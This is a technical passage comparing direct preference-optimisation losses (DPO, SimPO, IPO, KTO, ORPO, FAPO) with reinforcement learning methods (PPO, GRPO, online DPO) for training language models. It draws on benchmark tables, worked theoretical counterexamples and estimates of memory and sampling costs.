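*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, compares three direct losses by using each to train an early SFT model on UltraFeedback and averaging the results over a set of benchmarks. Before this training, the SFT model scored 55.7.

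| Method | Settings tried | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model, but it was also run six times with different settings. Its scores varied by more than ten points across those runs, far more than the gap between the best results of any two methods. Its best run used one pass through the data, and the same settings with three passes scored 53.4. The single DPO run also used three passes. With three passes and the same learning rate as that run, length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, so its advantage over DPO may come from shorter training.

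*SimPO* had already tested length normalisation on DPO and found a significant gain in only one setting, where the preference data strongly favoured long answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) nevertheless kept the length-normalised loss, with a beta of 5 for every model. It searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because performance peaked at different points for different tasks and then declined.

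SimPO did better after a proper hyperparameter search. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares it with DPO for training the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. After a search over dataset size, learning rate, beta and target margin, SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks, against 63.4 for DPO. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 70% of that gap. SimPO was slightly ahead on both coding tests, so the choice of benchmarks can also change the ranking.

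### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Another way to make a comparison fair is to give every loss the same settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did this with Qwen models, using pairs built from the models' own solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. (This is not the Li who worked on AIHF.) Among 20 DPO-style losses, each run with five random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

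| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may come from its settings. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5 for every model size. To reach that target, the chosen response's per-token log-likelihood must exceed the rejected one's by 5, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. The more usual ratio of target to beta requires a difference of only 0.3 to 0.5. Such a small beta also gives almost every pair the same weight. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) warns that SimPO collapses with a beta of 0.1 and three passes through the data, which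 are the settings Li used.

In Li's test of 20 losses, ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. This difference was not significant because Li set the threshold at 0.0026 to account for the many comparisons. Five runs per method can miss a real difference of that size, so the lack of a significant winner does not show that the losses are equivalent.

The reversal at 7 billion parameters is also uncertain. Li found that a fault in the training software had made repeated runs identical whatever the random seed, fixed it, and reran the main comparisons at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Two corrected DPO runs at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, as large as SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion.

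GSM8K scores also partly measure formatting. The 3-billion-parameter starting model got 62.9% of answers right under lenient marking but only 10.7% when the answer had to appear in the required form. On MATH, a harder test, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another, although their GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points. A loss that teaches the expected format can therefore seem to improve a model's mathematics much more than it does.

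Copying each method's published settings doesn't solve the problem either. In the baseline experiments of *GAW-PO* (2026), SimPO did not learn at all at its official learning rate of 0.000001, so the experiments used twice that rate. KTO got worse at rates above 0.000001. IPO came without a recipe for language models, so the experiments set its parameter $\tau$ to 0.1, the same value as DPO's beta. This sets a target of 5 for the log-ratio margin, whereas the best $\tau$ for chat in Gorbatovski and colleagues' search was 0.001, which sets a target of 500.

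### Learning a user's style

Most of these tests measure general helpfulness or mathematics. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares direct losses on imitating how a particular person writes Amazon reviews. It scores how closely the generated reviews match the wording of the person's real ones, using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

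| Method | Films, ROUGE-1 | Films, ROUGE-L | Music, ROUGE-1 | Music, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.355 | 0.154 | 0.371 | 0.165 |
| IPO | 0.252 | 0.117 | 0.161 | 0.089 |
| CPO | 0.320 | 0.137 | 0.359 | 0.159 |
| KTO | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.364 | 0.166 |
| ORPO | 0.345 | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.164 |

No variant consistently beat DPO. KTO scored slightly higher than DPO on ROUGE-L and slightly lower on ROUGE-1, and ORPO was close to both. IPO has performed well after a thorough hyperparameter search, so its very poor results on music reviews were more likely caused by an unsuitable target margin than by the squared loss itself. ROUGE is also biased against responses that capture someone's style in different words.

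Jin and colleagues got larger differences by changing the pairs. On a separate task of writing book reviews, ordinary DPO used the user's real text as the chosen response and a base model's output as the rejected one, and scored 0.332 on ROUGE-1. Their method samples ten candidates and selects a pair using both the gap in ROUGE score and how well the model already ranks the two. It scored 0.386 with the same DPO loss.

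### When most of the response is fixed

The choice of loss can matter more when responses have a rigid format. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes settings for the software that recommends products on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, including which sources to search and how much weight to give to likely clicks or purchases. The values of these settings make up only about 10% of the tokens in each response, and most of the other tokens are the same in the chosen and rejected versions.

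DPO tended to break the format. This fits Yuan and colleagues' analysis of near-identical pairs, in which the words after the point where the responses differ become less likely. Making a few words less likely does little harm in an essay, but it can make a settings file unusable if it leads to even one misplaced bracket.

ORPO preserved the format because its SFT term trains on the whole chosen response. The MARS developers objected that averaging over all tokens dilutes the preference signal. Suppose the values make up 10% of the tokens in each response, with an average log-probability of −1 in the chosen response and −2 in the rejected one, and every other token has probability 1. Averaging over the whole response shrinks the difference in log-probability from 1 to 0.1. But ORPO compares log-odds, which magnify differences between highly predictable responses, so its margin falls by less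 than half, from 1.31 using only the values to 0.74 using the whole response.

Their replacement, FAPO, keeps the SFT term on the full response but computes the log-odds only from the values that differ. In live tests, it raised the share of users who made a purchase by 3.7% relative to ORPO in one part of the site and by 1.4% in another. Each figure comes from a single training run. The developers also changed how they chose and weighted the pairs for FAPO, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from the new score.

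## Comparison with reinforcement learning on a separate reward model

Well-tuned direct losses perform about equally well, so choosing among them matters less than choosing between direct training and reinforcement learning on a separate reward model. Both methods can in theory produce the same policy. Reinforcement learning has usually done better in practice, but most comparisons change several things at once.

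### Why both routes should reach the same policy

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the argument. The two-stage method finds the reward that makes the labels most probable, then the best policy for that reward, whereas DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward makes the labels most probable. If the explicit and implicit rewards can take exactly the same values, both methods maximise the same likelihood over the same set of rewards. They therefore find the same reward, and DPO's policy is already the best one for it.

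The proof holds for any number of pairs, but like DPO's derivation it assumes exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the best policy. Exact optimisation is unrealistic because developers normally stop training well before DPO's loss reaches its minimum.

A second argument is that the reward model should, if anything, do harm. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model fitted to preference pairs therefore contains no more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and the policy's samples contain no new human judgements.

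### Responses that appear in no pair

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a different team from the one behind CPO, prove that every policy the two-stage method can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but not the other way round. Their counterexample resembles the small case, except that the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of zero. The only label is "A preferred to B". If the policy gives A and B probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

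$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

This is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the loss just as well as (1, 0, 0). The KL-penalised objective excludes (0.1, 0, 0.9) because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves C's probability at zero.

The counterexample depends on C's reference probability being zero. A real language model gives every response some probability, and then a faulty reward model can lead to the same result. Suppose C's reference probability is 0.001, A and B share the rest equally, and beta is 0.1. Rewards of (1, 0, 2) for A, B and C fit the label as well as (1, 0, 0), but the optimal policy for them gives C a probability of 98%. The two-stage method avoids this only if the reward model scores C sensibly even though C appears in no pair.

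One advantage of an explicit reward model is that it can lower its scores for both the chosen and rejected responses without raising its score for a third response, whereas likelihood displacement in DPO raises the third response's implicit reward. PPO also applies the KL penalty to the responses it samples, including those outside the preference data.

Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. Both DPO and the explicit reward model overrated some responses that appeared in no pair. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO kept the overrated responses unlikely. But the missing penalty is probably only part of the explanation. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to DPO didn't fully close the gap.

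### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

DPO can also go wrong when the pairs cover every response, because a neural network can't produce every possible set of probabilities. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct an example with a policy that has a single adjustable weight $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big)$$

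The three entries are the probabilities of A, B and C. In the reference model, $\theta$ is zero and the three are equally likely. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, so the policy should lower $\theta$. But suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. Judges prefer A, and the policy can raise A's implicit reward above C's only by raising $\theta$. The results below assume a beta of 1 and unlimited, unbiased labels.

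| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Best for the KL-penalised objective | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

DPO's result depends on which pairs the developers collected, and one choice makes the policy worse than the reference model. An explicit reward model that can give each response its own score would recover the true rewards in both cases, and reinforcement learning would then reach the result in the last row. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to DPO's loss so that the implicit reward can fit preferences the policy can't represent. AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

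The reward model can be the limited one instead. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods under unlimited data and exact optimisation. It also considers online DPO, which trains on responses sampled from the current policy. In its analysis, the original judges label these responses.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best policy? | Result |
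|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage method at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No, and both express the same rewards | Equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and they express different rewards | Either can win |

Online DPO can outperform reinforcement learning in the fourth case because it fits its reward most closely to the responses the policy currently writes. In the second case, it sometimes still falls short of reinforcement learning, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the two closer.

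To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues deliberately limited GPT-2 models of 774 million parameters. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the reward model's last block and linear head. In the first test, reinforcement learning used the true reward, a considerable advantage that real developers don't have.

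For networks of equal size, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the one that falls short. An explicit reward model has to score only finished responses. A policy has to choose each token, which requires knowing how good the possible continuations are. Write $y_{\le t}$ for the tokens so far, including the latest one. If the response is unfinished, their value is

$$q(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,q(x,y_{\le t},s)\Big)$$

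where $s$ is a possible next token. The value of a finished response is its reward. For example, suppose the reference model is equally likely to finish with either of two tokens, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to 0. The value before that choice is 0.62 when beta is 1 and 0.93 when it is 0.1. The policy therefore has to learn a function that mixes the reward with the reference model's habits, even if the reward itself is simple.

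### When there are few pairs

This extra complexity can also mean that DPO needs more data. Shi and colleagues analyse responses of two tokens, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the explicit reward's squared error is at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and DPO's is at least about $d/n$. DPO does worse because the value of the first token, unlike its reward, depends on many features.

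The bounds show an advantage for the explicit reward only when data are scarce. If five of 1,000 features matter and constants are ignored, the bounds at 5,000 pairs are 0.08 for the explicit reward and 0.2 for DPO. At 100,000 pairs they are 0.019 and 0.01, so they no longer show an advantage for the explicit reward. The result also requires a fitting method that favours rewards with few features, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't use one.

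Their experiments are at least consistent with this. They trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs about safety or overall quality, and the explicit reward was more accurate when there were few pairs.

### Why a detour through a reward can help

Swamy and colleagues tested the equivalence argument by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts offline and online, using DPO's loss and the same settings for both. The offline run used the original preference pairs. For the online run, they fitted an explicit reward model to those pairs, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and trained it on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The online policy won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points higher when they reduced the amount of preference data.

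They then tested several explanations. The online run took no more training steps than the offline one. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra examples make optimisation easier. Online training still improved a DPO policy when all the preference data came from the SFT model alone, which is evidence against the idea that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data.

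The explanation they favour is that judging is simpler than writing. If a simple function can recognise a good summary, a neural network may need fewer examples to learn that function than to learn to write a good summary. If so, fitting a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

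If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about one point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L overlap with a human-written summary. A judge has to know the human summary to compute that score, and a model that knows it can copy it. Online training did not improve results on this task, although a second pass of offline DPO improved them slightly.

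These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the theory. But Razin and colleagues' models ranked Hamiltonian cycles they could not write, and their paraphrase tests suggest that implicit rewards fail because they depend on exact wording, not because writing is hard. The two-word result could fit either explanation, because a large dataset may already contain most plausible two-word summaries.

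### PPO and DPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic-HH, once with PPO and once with DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and judged the other 28% ties. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses each round and a reward model labels them. PPO's lead over that version was smaller, at 36% to 28% with 36% ties.

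The differences were larger on the safety and programming tasks in the next table. The safety tests used SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety and helpfulness judgements, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The programming tests used two sets of problems, APPS and CodeContests, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
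| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The results of both methods depended heavily on the training setup. Starting DPO from a model trained on general instructions produced a model that gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. The rate reached 95.8% when the team first used SFT on safe responses from the dataset and removed pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe. The model trained with PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score, until the team normalised the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly moved the reference model towards the policy.

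DPO's score of zero on CodeContests looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method, because the model was writing meaningless code. Program tests supplied the rewards on both programming tasks, so those results don't measure the value of a learned reward. PPO's advantage depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the SFT model's 30.0%.

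Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with both methods on five datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic-HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

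PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but the choice of dataset changed DPO's score by up to 6.3 points. PPO did better on coding (by 2.9 points) and reasoning (by 1.3), and worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). It also did better on safety, by 2.3 points, almost entirely because DPO did badly there after training on Chatbot Arena data.

Better reward models did little to improve PPO's average score. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the gain coming from school mathematics. Training the smaller reward model on more data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average fell to 61.6.

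### Fresh samples, explicit rewards and losses

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in three ways. It trains on fresh samples from the policy, uses an explicit reward, and has a different loss. The experiments above can't show which of these differences produced PPO's lead. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates them better by using the same source of rewards throughout.

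| Comparison | Samples | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO (Xu and colleagues; Ivison and colleagues) | Different | Different | Different |
| Online and offline DPO (Swamy and colleagues) | Different | Different | Same |
| Online and offline DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Different | Same | Same |
| Online DPO and GRPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Same | Same | Different |

GRPO weights each sampled response by its reward minus the average for the prompt. If two of four responses are correct and earn a reward of one, while the others earn zero, the correct ones get a weight of +0.5 and the others −0.5. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would make these weights +1 and −1. Online DPO instead picks one better and one worse response from the group and gives the pair DPO's usual weight.

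Lanchantin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions. A reward model of the same size scored answers to general requests, and Math-Verify checked answers to mathematics problems. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. In semi-online DPO, the copy that wrote responses received the policy's new weights every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The AlpacaEval 2 results are length-adjusted win rates, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

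| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | – | – | – | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 | – |
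| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Training on fresh samples made the largest difference. Moving from offline to online DPO added 12 to 30 points on general requests and 5 on mathematics, with the same loss and source of rewards. Switching from online DPO to GRPO had a smaller and less consistent effect. On general requests, GRPO scored lower in three of the four columns but higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. On mathematics, the online and semi-online methods all scored within two points of one another.

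The effect of the explicit reward alone is harder to measure, but one of Swamy and colleagues' control experiments comes close. Training on GPT-4o's labels of the SFT model's summaries gave about the same results as training on an explicit reward model's labels of that model's summaries. The reward model became useful when it labelled summaries from a policy already trained with DPO. Similarly, Fisch and colleagues' single distilled reward model did no better than DPO on ordinary helpfulness data, where the policy trained on existing responses. An explicit reward therefore seems to help mainly by labelling fresh samples. DPO's implicit reward can also label them, as in DICE, though Lin and colleagues got larger gains with explicit labels.

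It is similarly hard to separate the causes in a commercial comparison from November 2026. Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify*, trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model to answer shopping queries with short codes that identify products. A smaller language model scored products for relevance. The team then trained the same starting model in several ways. In the table, relevance is a language model's score for the first ten products, and purchase recall is the share of purchased products that appear among those ten.

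| Training | Relevance | Purchase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2811 | 0.2840 |
| SFT on highly scored search results | 0.2930 | 0.2767 |
| SFT and DPO on search results | 0.2937 | – |
| SFT and DPO, adding the model's own candidates | 0.2950 | 0.2745 |
| GRPO | 0.2970 | 0.2782 |

SFT alone achieved three quarters of GRPO's improvement in relevance. Adding DPO on search results brought only a small further gain. Including the model's own candidates helped more, but it also changed the data and training schedule, so the authors warn that this comparison "does not isolate the effect of the preference loss". GRPO's small lead may also not be due to the method itself, because data and training budgets differed across methods.

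Purchase recall fell with every method for which Kangaspunta and colleagues measured it. They point out that shoppers can't buy products they never saw, so the measure gives no credit for good new suggestions. Training may also have moved the model towards the judge's taste and away from shoppers'. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### When fresh samples are not enough

Sampling from the policy helps only if the policy sometimes produces a good response. If the reference model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts, an online method will need about a million samples to see one, unless training on other responses makes correct solutions more likely. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the number of rounds online DPO needs may grow exponentially as beta shrinks. They prove a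 similar result for a method that seeks a policy no other policy can reliably beat and that also works for cyclic preferences.

GRPO has the same weakness, because when every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average and the group contributes nothing to the update. XPO, a variant of online DPO, offers one remedy by adding a term that lowers the likelihood of responses sampled from the reference model. This encourages the policy to generate responses that the reference model rarely produces.

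### Memory and sampling costs

Reinforcement learning takes more memory mainly because of PPO's critic. Zeng and colleagues point out that GRPO avoids the critic by using other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. RLOO, a simpler method, also avoids it by subtracting the average reward of the other responses. The table gives estimated memory for networks of 8 billion parameters each. The estimates use a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training with AdamW, and two bytes per parameter for a frozen one. They leave out the memory needed to process the text itself.

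| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory | Generates text during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reward, reference | 288 GB | Yes |
| GRPO or RLOO | Policy | Reward, reference | 160 GB | Yes |
| Online DPO | Policy | Reward, reference | 160 GB | Yes |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB | No |

Computing the reference model's log-likelihoods in advance lowers offline DPO's memory requirement to 128 GB. In the other methods, a program that checks answers can replace the reward model, saving 16 GB. Where no such program exists, developers also have to train or obtain a reward model.

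Without the critic, the main extra computation is generating text. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another eight for generation in most of their runs. Swamy and colleagues generated 25 summaries for each prompt and trained on only two of them.

Generating responses is easier to manage with DPO because its loss doesn't require them to come from the current policy. Other machines can generate a large batch in parallel while training continues. PPO can correct for slightly outdated samples, but developers usually allow only a few updates before sampling again. On mathematics, semi-online DPO updated the generating model's weights only every 100 steps and lost no accuracy, so much of the benefit of fresh samples may be available without generating new text at every step.
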